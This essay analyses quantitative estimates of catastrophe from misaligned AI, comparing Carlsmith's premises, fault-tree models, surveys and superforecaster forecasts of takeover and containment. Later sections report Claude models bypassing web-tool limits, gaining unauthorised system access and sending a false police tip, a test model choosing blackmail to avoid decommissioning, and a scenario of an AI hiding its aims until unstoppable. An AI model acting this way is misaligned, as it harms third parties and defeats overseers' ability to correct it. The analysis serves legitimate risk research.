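# Which Assumptions Drive Quantitative Estimates of Catastrophe from Misaligned AI

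## The models and what it means for an assumption to drive them

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues objectives that its developers and users did not intend. Much misalignment is harmless or just irritating. The serious worry is about systems that can plan, and that can work out that money, computing power and influence over people would help with almost any plan. Such a system could have reason to take power from humans and resist correction, whatever its objective. The most severe outcome is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss includes futures where people survive but no longer have any say over what happens next.

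A few researchers have used explicit models to estimate the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Most of them divide the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Such a model is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. An assumption drives the estimate if changing that assumption alone changes the result a lot. The usual candidates are how soon advanced AI arrives, how strongly companies and governments want to deploy it, how hard it is to align, and whether humans could contain and correct a system that went wrong. Ranking these assumptions has some practical use, because a funder who thought the estimate depended mainly on alignment would spend money differently from one who thought it depended mainly on correction.

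There are few quantitative models of catastrophe from misaligned AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as still qualitative, with uncertainty described through narratives and sets of scenarios. Much of the quantitative work derives from a single report.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith asked how likely misaligned AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what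 the system would gain from holding power over people.

The argument has six premises, each with a probability:

1. Timelines (65%). By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%). There are strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith's main doubt is that collections of narrower, specialised systems might do the same work.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
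4. High-impact failures (65%). Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, or roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
5. Disempowerment (40%). This power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe (95%). That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The 40% for Disempowerment, for instance, is the chance that AI disempowers humanity given that APS systems exist, alignment has proved hard and the damage has already passed a trillion dollars.

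Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. The running product falls from 65% to 52%, then to 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that violate one of the premises, such as a disaster from a system that nobody had much incentive to build.

The premises correspond only loosely to the factors often proposed as the main driver. Competition between developers, for example, has no premise of its own. Incentives covers whether people want APS systems, while the pressure to deploy a doubtful system before a rival does enters under Alignment difficulty and again under High-impact failures. Correction is also split between premises. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", smaller early failures that alert people to the problem, and counts a good response to them as a reason to doubt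 High-impact failures. The chance of recovering after a trillion dollars of damage falls under Disempowerment. So we may learn little about competition from a finding that "incentives" matter little in this model.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly. The central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and on which considerations were salient that day. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith put the overall estimate above 10%, but didn't give new values for the separate premises. Carlsmith also tried high-end and low-end values for all the premises. The high-end set gave about 40%. The low-end set gave 0.1%, according to Carlsmith's comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the draft. At least one copy of the report has about 1% instead, perhaps because of a lost decimal point.

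Carlsmith published only the totals for the two scenarios, 0.1% and 40%, and not the six values behind each, so no one can rank the premises by how much they contribute to the range.

### A fault tree, a map and a calculating model

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an older model, ASI-PATH. It is a fault tree, a tool that safety engineers use for nuclear plants and other systems. The analyst puts an accident at the top and traces it "backward to its root causes", to quote the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). In ASI-PATH, the accident is that a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, gains overwhelming power and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

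Six conditions must all hold for that to happen. Three concern capability: an AI that improves itself can become superintelligent, someone builds the "seed" AI that starts the process, and containment fails. The other three concern what the AI does next: attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum's model is conjunctive, like Carlsmith's, but divides the problem differently. Containment has a large branch of its own. None of the six conditions covers timing or incentives, though Barrett and Baum discuss how an earlier or later seed AI would change the prospects for control. They assume, for the purposes of the paper, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith puts 95% on the view that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be one.

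ASI-PATH cannot rank its conditions because each is either true or false. Barrett and Baum judged that assigning them rigorous probabilities would take research well beyond their paper, but they singled out one uncertainty about the tree's structure as especially important. They did not know whether one working safety measure would be enough or every measure would have to work, so they labelled the gates under the node for human attempts at safe goals "AND/OR?".

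The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether one working safety measure is enough or all of them have to work. Suppose there are four measures, each with an even chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four do, which happens about 6% of the time. If all four have to work, safety fails about 94% of the time. In the second case, this part of the model is disjunctive, meaning that the failure of any one measure is enough to cause trouble.

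The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project had a broader scope. David Manheim (2021) introduced it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* as an attempt to map the debate's main hypotheses and cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's mind). The map built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that evidence about the first should shift one's estimate of the second. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers arguments by analogy, possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of later progress, the effects of safety research, and the ways humans might lose control.

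The 2022 report maps disagreements and does not rank assumptions by their influence. The project's software can take probability estimates, but the report's abstract mentions no numerical sensitivity result.

The calculations came a year later, when *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) put Carlsmith's six premises into Analytica, a program for building quantitative models as diagrams, and then extended the result in several directions. Martin and Englander had both worked on the earlier map, but the 2023 model takes its basic structure from Carlsmith, so its agreement with other work built on the same premises should not count as wholly independent evidence.

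### Swing: moving one premise at a time

The simplest measure of how much an input matters is its swing, the change in the output when that input moves and the others stay fixed. Carlsmith did not publish this calculation, but the six numbers in the report are enough to do it. One way is to treat one premise as certain and keep Carlsmith's values for the other five.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise were certain | Total multiplied by |
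|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% | 1.54 |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 1.25 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 2.5 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | 1.54 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 2.5 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 1.05 |

Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment tie for first, but the last column is just 1 divided by the second. If the total is P and one premise has probability p, raising that premise to certainty changes the total to P/p. The table therefore ranks the premises by how far Carlsmith's starting values fall below 1, and Catastrophe comes last because its value was already close to 1.

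The calculation is still useful for showing what a given revision would require. Certainty about Timelines would have raised the total only to 7.9%, so within this product, faster AI progress cannot by itself explain the 2022 update to more than 10%. Only two premises, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, could have produced the update alone, and either would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%. Several smaller changes together could also have produced it. Getting from Carlsmith's central values to the high-end scenario's 40% requires raising at least three premises, because certainty about both Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment brings the total only to 32%.

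Changing one premise can lower the total much more easily than raise it, because a conjunctive model multiplies its premises together. Strong doubt about one premise can bring the total close to zero, but even certainty about one can raise it only by a limited amount. For example, lowering Alignment difficulty from 40% to about 0.8%, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the total from 5.1% to 0.1%. Setting any of the six premises to zero would remove the whole risk, so that test cannot rank them.

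Equal proportional changes also produce a tie. If any one of the six probabilities falls by a tenth of its value, the total falls by a tenth, from 5.1% to about 4.6%. Because the total, P, is a pure product of the inputs, the derivative of log P with respect to the log of any input is exactly 1. Any ranking of the inputs therefore has to come from the range over which the analyst lets each one vary.

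Suppose an analyst thinks Timelines could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, but is fairly sure that Alignment difficulty lies between 30% and 50%. With every other assumption held at Carlsmith's value, varying Timelines moves the total between 0.8% and 7.1%, while varying Alignment difficulty moves it only between 3.9% and 6.4%. If Alignment difficulty instead has the 10% to 90% range and Timelines runs from 55% to 75%, Alignment difficulty has the larger effect. It moves the total between 1.3% and 11.6%, compared with 4.3% to 5.9% for Timelines. These ranges are invented for illustration, but published rankings depend on their ranges in the same way, so a reader should check the ranges before the ranking.

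*Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a forum summary of Carlsmith's report, includes a Monte Carlo simulation that ran the model 100,000 times, each time drawing all six probabilities at random from the same range, 0.1 to 0.9. The product averaged about 1–2%, and most runs came out below 5%, although the post's own best guesses multiply to about 14%. The average is this low because the middle of the range is 0.5, and six 0.5s multiplied together give about 1.6%. Since the six inputs are interchangeable in this set-up, none can rank first except by luck in the draws, so the simulation can't show which premise matters.

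### Share of spread, and telling low risk from high

To calculate an input's swing, an analyst needs a range for that input, and can base it on real disagreement by asking a group of people for their estimates. An input can also be called a driver if it accounts for much of the variation in the total across respondents. The part of that variation attributable to an input is its share of spread.

The calculation uses logarithms, because they turn a product into a sum:

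log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₆

If respondents' answers to the different premises are unrelated, the variance of log P is the sum of the variances of the six log probabilities, and each input's share is its variance divided by that sum. If the answers are related, for example because people who expect AI soon also expect alignment to be hard, the variance of log P also includes covariance terms for pairs of inputs, and the analyst has to decide how to divide these between the inputs.

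The log scale treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as equal to a move from 1% to 10%. This suits an estimate made by multiplying probabilities, but it also gives great weight to very low answers. If everyone else says 80%, a respondent who says 0.1% adds far more to the spread than one who says 30%.

Another approach is to run the model many times, sort the runs into low-risk and high-risk groups, and find the input whose values differ most between them. This is useful because only one future will happen, and an average risk of 5% could describe either a world where the danger is moderate whatever we learn or a mixture of many nearly safe worlds and a few terrible ones. The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* argues that the distribution of risk around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate. According to the essay, when a model has many steps that must all happen, worlds with very low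 risk will outnumber worlds with very high risk. An input that distinguishes the two kinds of world is therefore worth watching even if it doesn't have the largest swing.

These meanings can point to three different inputs within one model. An invented model, for example, multiplies the probabilities of three steps, A, B and C. All respondents put A at 40%. Nine in ten put B at 80%, and the tenth puts it at 0.1%. Half put C at 30% and half at 90%, regardless of their views on B. A run is high-risk if its total is above 20%. Swing calculations use the agreed value for A, the majority's value for B and the average for C.

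| Step | Total multiplied by, if the step were certain | Share of spread | Average value in high-risk runs | Average value in low-risk runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 1.25 | 93% | 80% | 65% |
| C | 1.67 | 7% | 90% | 35% |

A has the largest swing because it starts lowest, but it explains none of the disagreement because all the respondents agree on it. B accounts for nearly all the spread because one respondent in ten puts it at 0.1%. If those respondents had said 20%, C would have accounted for the largest share of the spread, at 64%. C is also the step that best separates high-risk runs from low-risk ones. When B is at 80%, as it usually is, the total is 29% if C is high and 10% if C is low, which is enough to move a run across the line between high and low risk.

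The figures in the table are all correct, but they answer different questions. A is the assumption where a change of mind could raise the estimate most. B best explains why the respondents' totals differ by orders of magnitude. C matters most for a decision that depends on whether the risk exceeds 20%, but this depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 1%, B sorts every run correctly, while C doesn't help because it averages 60% both above and below the threshold.

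## The case that containing and correcting AI matters most

On Carlsmith's own numbers, Disempowerment ties with Alignment difficulty for the largest swing. In two later sets of numbers, the biggest disagreement is about Disempowerment, meaning whether people could still stop a misaligned system that was already in use and gaining power. One set comes from a 2022 survey of people who follow the debate about AI risk, and the other from a 2023 exercise with superforecasters, generalist forecasters selected for a strong record on short-range questions.

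Alex Bates, who ran the survey, suggested that people who don't worry about AI may think of it much as they think of virus research: governments will do it, somebody will be careless and start a pandemic, and then somebody will probably invent a vaccine. Such a person can agree that alignment is hard and that someone will deploy a dangerous system anyway, but still give a low overall probability of catastrophe because they expect people to contain the system. Containment here means any way of stopping the system, whether by confining it, fighting it or bargaining with it.

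### Bates's survey

Bates, a health economist posting under the name Froolow, wrote *Dissolving AI Risk* for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. Entrants had to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be once someone had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Bates searched two online forums for models that could answer this and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it that put new numbers into much the same steps. Bates therefore kept Carlsmith's structure, changed some of the steps and collected new estimates.

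Bates left out timelines, including Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, because the contest's premise was that AGI would be invented. Bates also added a step in which nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity, so the total excludes misuse and covers only AI that is out of control.

Bates also changed High-impact failures, which affects the case for containment. Bates left out the power-seeking and the trillion dollars of damage, and asked only whether AGI meets "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage. In the next step, which Bates calls scaling, AGI goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity. Scaling therefore covers more than Carlsmith's Disempowerment, including whether the AI abuses its access at all and whether people respond well to early failures, so it will tend to matter more.

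Bates recruited 42 respondents through the blog Astral Codex Ten and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen described themselves as full or marginal experts. The table gives their average answers, each conditional on the steps above it. The last column, which Bates did not publish, divides the gap between the two totals among the steps on a log scale.

| Step | All respondents | Experts | Share of the gap |
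|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | −5% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% | 8% |
| Nobody deliberately tasks AGI with catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% | 23% |
| AGI meets high-impact inputs | 85.1% | 85.9% | 2% |
| Scaling | 57.0% | 75.9% | 62% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 10% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% | 100% |

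Differing beliefs about scaling, the step that covers containment, account for 62% of the gap between the experts' total and the full sample's, measured on a log scale. The experts' total is 1.58 times the full sample's, and their scaling figure is 1.33 times the full sample's. If the full sample had agreed with the experts only about scaling, its total would have risen from 18.7% to 24.9%, still short of the experts' 29.6%. Bates's conclusion that beliefs about containment appeared to drive almost all of the difference is therefore too strong.

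Bates could fairly reply that the next largest contribution, 23%, comes from the misuse step, which has little to do with how dangerous a misaligned system would be. The experts thought deliberate misuse less likely than the non-experts did, which leaves more probability for AI going wrong by itself. Without the misuse step, scaling accounts for 81% of the remaining gap. The groups barely differ on alignment, and Bates concluded that there is no point in trying to persuade non-experts that alignment will be tricky, because they already think so.

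Another oddity of the comparison is that the full sample includes the experts. Bates averaged the log odds of the answers, so we can calculate the averages for the other 28 respondents if we assume that everybody answered every question. Those averages are about 46% on scaling and 14% in total. Scaling then explains 64% of the gap between these respondents and the experts, so the overlap between the groups hardly affects the result.

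Respondents also estimated the total risk directly. These estimates were further apart, at 23.2% for the full sample and 39.1% for the experts, and scaling explains only 55% of that gap. So the experts may have had other reasons for worry that the six steps did not include.

The sample included only fourteen self-described experts, so a few different answers could have changed the result. Bates also suspected a selection effect, since people who are very worried about AI are the most likely to spend years becoming experts on it. If so, the gap may only mean that people who doubt containment are drawn to the field. The gap would still show which belief separates the groups, but it would be poor evidence that the experts are right.

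### Safe runs and dangerous runs

Bates's other argument for containment comes from a simulation. Each of 5,000 runs picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers, so a single run might combine one person's view of incentives with another's view of alignment. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. About half of Bates's runs gave a result below 3%, and around 5% of them gave 50% or more. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% comes from one way of averaging these runs, and readers disputed it.

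Bates called runs under 3% safe and runs over 35% dangerous, then plotted the answers used in each group for every step. The two curves for incentives overlapped almost completely, so answers to that step did not distinguish the groups. For alignment, the safe runs included a cluster of low answers that the dangerous runs lacked, and Bates took a value of 20% or below as a strong sign of safety.

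The misuse step, with a dividing line at about 60%, and the scaling step, with one at about 50%, were even more informative. Bates then excluded the misuse step, reasonably, because a world where somebody uses AI to kill most people is hardly safe. That left scaling, so Bates concluded that questions about containment would teach us more than questions about any other single step. This conclusion rests partly on the practical decision to exclude the closest alternative.

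Much of this result follows from arithmetic. If six probabilities multiply to more than 35%, each must be above 35%, so a dangerous run cannot include a low answer at any step. The steps that best separate the two groups will therefore be the ones where respondents often give low answers. Scaling and the misuse step have the lowest averages in the survey, followed by alignment. A swing calculation puts them in the same order. Raising the probability of scaling to 100% would multiply the full sample's total by 1.75, compared with 1.60 for the misuse step and 1.37 for alignment. The simulation and the swing calculation are therefore nearly the same evidence.

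The comparison also leaves out every run between 3% and 35%, roughly four in ten. This matters for Bates's claim that if we could contain a hostile AI with a probability of about 60% or better, we would very likely be living in a safe world. A 60% chance of containment means a 40% chance of scaling. With the other five steps at their survey averages, the total would be 13%, which is neither safe nor dangerous by Bates's definitions. Many of the simulated runs with scaling at 40% do fall below 3%, but only because the simulation also drew a low answer for some other step.

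With every other step at its average, the probability at the scaling step would have to fall to about 9% to bring the total risk under 3%. The probability at the alignment step would have to fall only to about 12%, so containment has no advantage on this test. Good odds of containment do make a total risk above 35% very unlikely, because the probabilities of the other five steps would have to multiply to almost 90% to reach it, and their averages multiply to 33%.

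Readers can also take the opposite finding from the essay. In a draft of *Dissolving AI Risk*, the summary and conclusion both name the chance that alignment turns out to be easy as the "best early differentiator" between low-risk and high-risk worlds, but the results section favors containment. In the version Bates posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the summary names humanity's chance of stopping an AI that already has substantial resources, but the conclusion still names alignment. Bates probably corrected the summary and overlooked the conclusion. Containment is the better reading because the results section supports it in both versions, though Bates judged the matter from graphs and warned that they were very easy to misread by eye.

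### The superforecasters' answers

The 2023 exercise is stronger evidence that containment matters most, because it used Carlsmith's own premises and the disagreement was far larger. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own forecasts. Good Judgment gathered reviews and forecasts from 21 superforecasters, according to Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They first answered alone, and Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another. Other superforecasters added their judgments, and everyone could revise their answers one last time in May 2023. The table below shows the medians of the final answers, and its last column is again calculated from the published numbers.

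| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 100% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which is why those shares are negative and the other three add up to more than 100%. They thought alignment was more likely to be hard than he did, although some summaries of the exercise wrongly attribute their low total to optimism about alignment. They were more optimistic only about the later stages, especially Disempowerment, where their estimate was an eighth of Carlsmith's.

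Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 on Carlsmith's estimates, and 10.4% on the superforecasters'. Those figures are close for a question this speculative. But given such damage, Carlsmith's remaining premises imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' imply 2%. The superforecasters seem to expect something like a very expensive industrial accident, after which people get the problem under control.

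The case looks even stronger if we also count the High-impact failures premise, which is partly about correction. Together with Disempowerment, it accounts for 95% of the gap. But it also covers deployment decisions and whether systems seek power at all, so not all of its 30% can be credited to correction.

The Catastrophe premise's 27% share comes from a disagreement over how bad permanent disempowerment would be. Improving our ability to stop AI systems would not settle that disagreement, so this share does not count toward containment. Carlsmith regards the question as largely one of philosophy and ethics, and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

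The superforecasters' overall probability that all six premises are true was also 1%, about five times the product of their separate medians. A median of totals need not equal a product of medians, and people may also judge a whole story differently from its parts. The shares in the table therefore explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 0.2% product, but the medians alone can't show how much each premise contributes to the smaller gap between 5.1% and 1%. Disempowerment is still the obvious candidate for the main contributor, because replacing only Carlsmith's estimate for that premise with the superforecasters' 5% lowers his total to 0.6%.

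Part of that 5% may reflect the 2070 deadline in Carlsmith's question rather than confidence in human control. If dangerous systems arrive in the 2060s and take over in the 2080s, the answer to his question is no. Good Judgment also asked superforecasters about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, and they said 6%. By comparison, their estimate for Carlsmith's question is a little over 1% if APS systems are assumed to arrive by 2070 (their 1% overall divided by their 80% for Timelines).

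The two questions differ in other ways, so the deadline can't explain all of the difference between the forecasts. The later one does not require catastrophe to pass through Carlsmith's six premises, and the superforecasters must have understood AGI as a higher bar than APS systems, because they gave it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Still, a forecaster who gave Disempowerment a 5% chance could have meant that it would probably never happen, or only that it would probably not happen by the deadline. That distinction matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to spend money on containment.

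A warning shot helps only if the system can do enormous damage but is still weak enough for people to correct. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought this range of capability was narrow. If he is right, most systems that could do a trillion dollars of damage could also defeat attempts to stop them, so Disempowerment should be close to certain once High-impact failures has come true. Setting the probability of Disempowerment to 100% would raise the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 4.2% and remove most of their disagreement with Carlsmith's original total.

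So this objection casts doubt on the superforecasters' low number but supports the view that Disempowerment drives the result. If Disempowerment were certain, the product of their estimates would be 20 times higher, a much larger change than any other premise could produce. The product would be 4 times higher if High-impact failures were certain, and 1.7 times higher if Alignment difficulty were.

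Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates, though the exercise left him somewhat more sceptical of his original one. He had not found the arguments in their reviews very persuasive, and he was unsure how much weight their numbers deserved without persuasive arguments, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people put the risk lower. But he conceded that much of the disagreement was about how heavily to weigh familiar considerations. Good forecasters might be better at that than their written reasons suggest, so their unimpressive reviews are a weaker reason to dismiss their numbers than they first appear.

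### Detection and correction with today's systems

Neither group of respondents had much direct evidence about containment. Some has appeared since, but it concerns systems far weaker than those in Carlsmith's argument. In October, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases where its Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department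 a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

Correction was easy. Anthropic notified the agencies, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than a set of security incidents it had disclosed over the summer.

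Those earlier incidents are better evidence about detection, which went less smoothly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a batch of transcripts that the search missed and that staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

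So a developer with its own logs, looking for behaviour by its own models, took about seven months to find one of four serious incidents. This delay is a reason to doubt that people would notice early failures promptly. It matters mainly for High-impact failures, where Carlsmith counts the benefit of warning shots. It matters much less for Disempowerment, because Anthropic could read the transcripts afterwards and withdraw web access when it chose, and a system capable of disempowering humanity could presumably interfere with both. Carlsmith's 40% and the superforecasters' 5% for Disempowerment also assume that a trillion dollars of damage has already happened, and incidents this small give little reason to prefer one figure to the other.

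## The case that alignment difficulty matters most

One reason to think the estimate depends mainly on alignment difficulty is that people could contain a misaligned AI much more easily if they had other AI systems they could trust to help. If developers can build powerful systems that don't seek power, they will release fewer dangerous ones, and people will have reliable systems to use against those. If nobody can build such systems, every developer will have the same problem at once.

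Carlsmith made a version of this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected competition to keep a misaligned AI in check, much as it does companies and countries, and thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another. Carlsmith replied that getting a misaligned system to fight for you, in a way you would be happy with afterwards, is close to the alignment problem itself. He also expected alignment failures to occur across developers together, because whether any one developer's systems are aligned depends largely on whether anyone has worked out how to align them. He thought defences that don't rely on aligned AI, such as control over computing hardware, would be a temporary fix, if they worked at all.

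If Carlsmith is right, progress on alignment would lower the probabilities of both Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, so a calculation that changes one premise at a time understates the value of that progress.

The premise is also narrower than its name suggests, because it is only about how much harder safe systems are to build than unsafe ones. It could be false even if alignment is a hard research problem, as long as someone solves that problem and safe systems are then only slightly harder to build.

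### The reviewers' estimates

Carlsmith published twelve reviews of the report, with a table of the reviewers' probabilities. Nine reviewers gave a figure for every premise. They appear below with Carlsmith, in order of their overall estimates.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
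| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
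| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The overall figure is each reviewer's own estimate and may differ from the product of their answers. Kokotajlo's six answers, for example, multiply to only 44%. Three reviewers are missing from the table. Nate Soares gave the highest overall figure of any reviewer, above 77%, using a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. The philosopher David Wallace gave 2% overall but no figure for Catastrophe, and an anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001% overall but no figure for Alignment difficulty.

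Open Philanthropy approached some of the reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other. The table is therefore better evidence about why people disagree than about how many people hold each view.

Alignment difficulty has the widest range of any premise when measured as a ratio, with the highest answer in the table (80%) 800 times the lowest (0.1%). In percentage points, Disempowerment has a wider range, from 0.5% to 95%. A reviewer's answer on alignment doesn't determine their total, though. The first anonymous reviewer gave the 80% but ended up at 2%, because they expected warning shots and feedback to prevent High-impact failures. Aschenbrenner gave 40%, the same as Carlsmith, and disagreed with him mainly about correction and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. His total was still low, within a tenth of a percentage point of the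 total from Garfinkel, who gave 15% on alignment.

### Why the answers differ

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, called Alignment difficulty the most important point of disagreement in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. His probability estimates support this, though not overwhelmingly. On a log scale, this premise accounts for 39% of the gap between the product of his estimates and the product of Carlsmith's, compared with 30% for Timelines.

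Much of Carlsmith's case for the premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. Garfinkel accepted that the best plan for the vast majority of possible objectives would involve harmful grabs for power, but he doubted that this tells us much about the systems that training produces. A toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off illustrates the doubt. Nearly every journey requires the engine, so turning it on is the best move for nearly every possible objective. But if people penalise the car whenever it turns the engine on, it will quickly learn to leave it off. Adding thousands of possible speeds would make the engine useful for many more objectives without making it any harder for the car to learn to leave the engine off.

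Garfinkel also imagined an AI that learns from human feedback to avoid violence and to avoid one particular fire exit. In a new building, it walks through a different fire exit but still hurts nobody. It has misbehaved without seeking power, and Garfinkel saw no reason to think such cases would be rare. He argued that training would have to pass through many clumsy, visible attempts at violence or manipulation to turn a helpful assistant into an AI that takes over the world, and that people would penalise those attempts. He compared the problem to explosive trousers, which are easy to make by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but which no sensible way of making trousers produces by accident.

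Carlsmith was more worried about good behaviour done for bad reasons. An AI trained to do science might come to value learning as much as possible, work out that hurting people now would get it stopped, and behave well until nobody could stop it. Training would then reinforce the scheming along with the good behaviour. But Carlsmith agreed that directly training an AI to be averse to seeking power might work, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. Garfinkel agreed that the ability to plan might raise the risk substantially, but said he was fairly confused about how much. So the difference between 15% and 40% seems to depend mostly on how likely training is to produce a planner with a hidden objective, and neither of them claimed to know how likely that is.

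David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave 0.1%. The table's summary of his review says that he wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence. He has since set out his objections at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he points out that an agent doesn't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

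Slight misalignment would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He argues that the standard examples of training gone wrong mostly involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Language models understand what people want far better. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

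But a chatbot's answer to a question about ethics is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic model in a fictional test where it could stop its own decommissioning by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The model recognized the moral problem, noting that the threat could be considered blackmail and calling it an ethical grey area, but decided to make it anyway.

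Thorstad's arguments also fall far short of justifying his number. If nobody has established a claim, that is a good reason to doubt it, but not enough to put the odds at a thousand to one against it. Garfinkel made similar objections to instrumental convergence but gave a probability 150 times higher.

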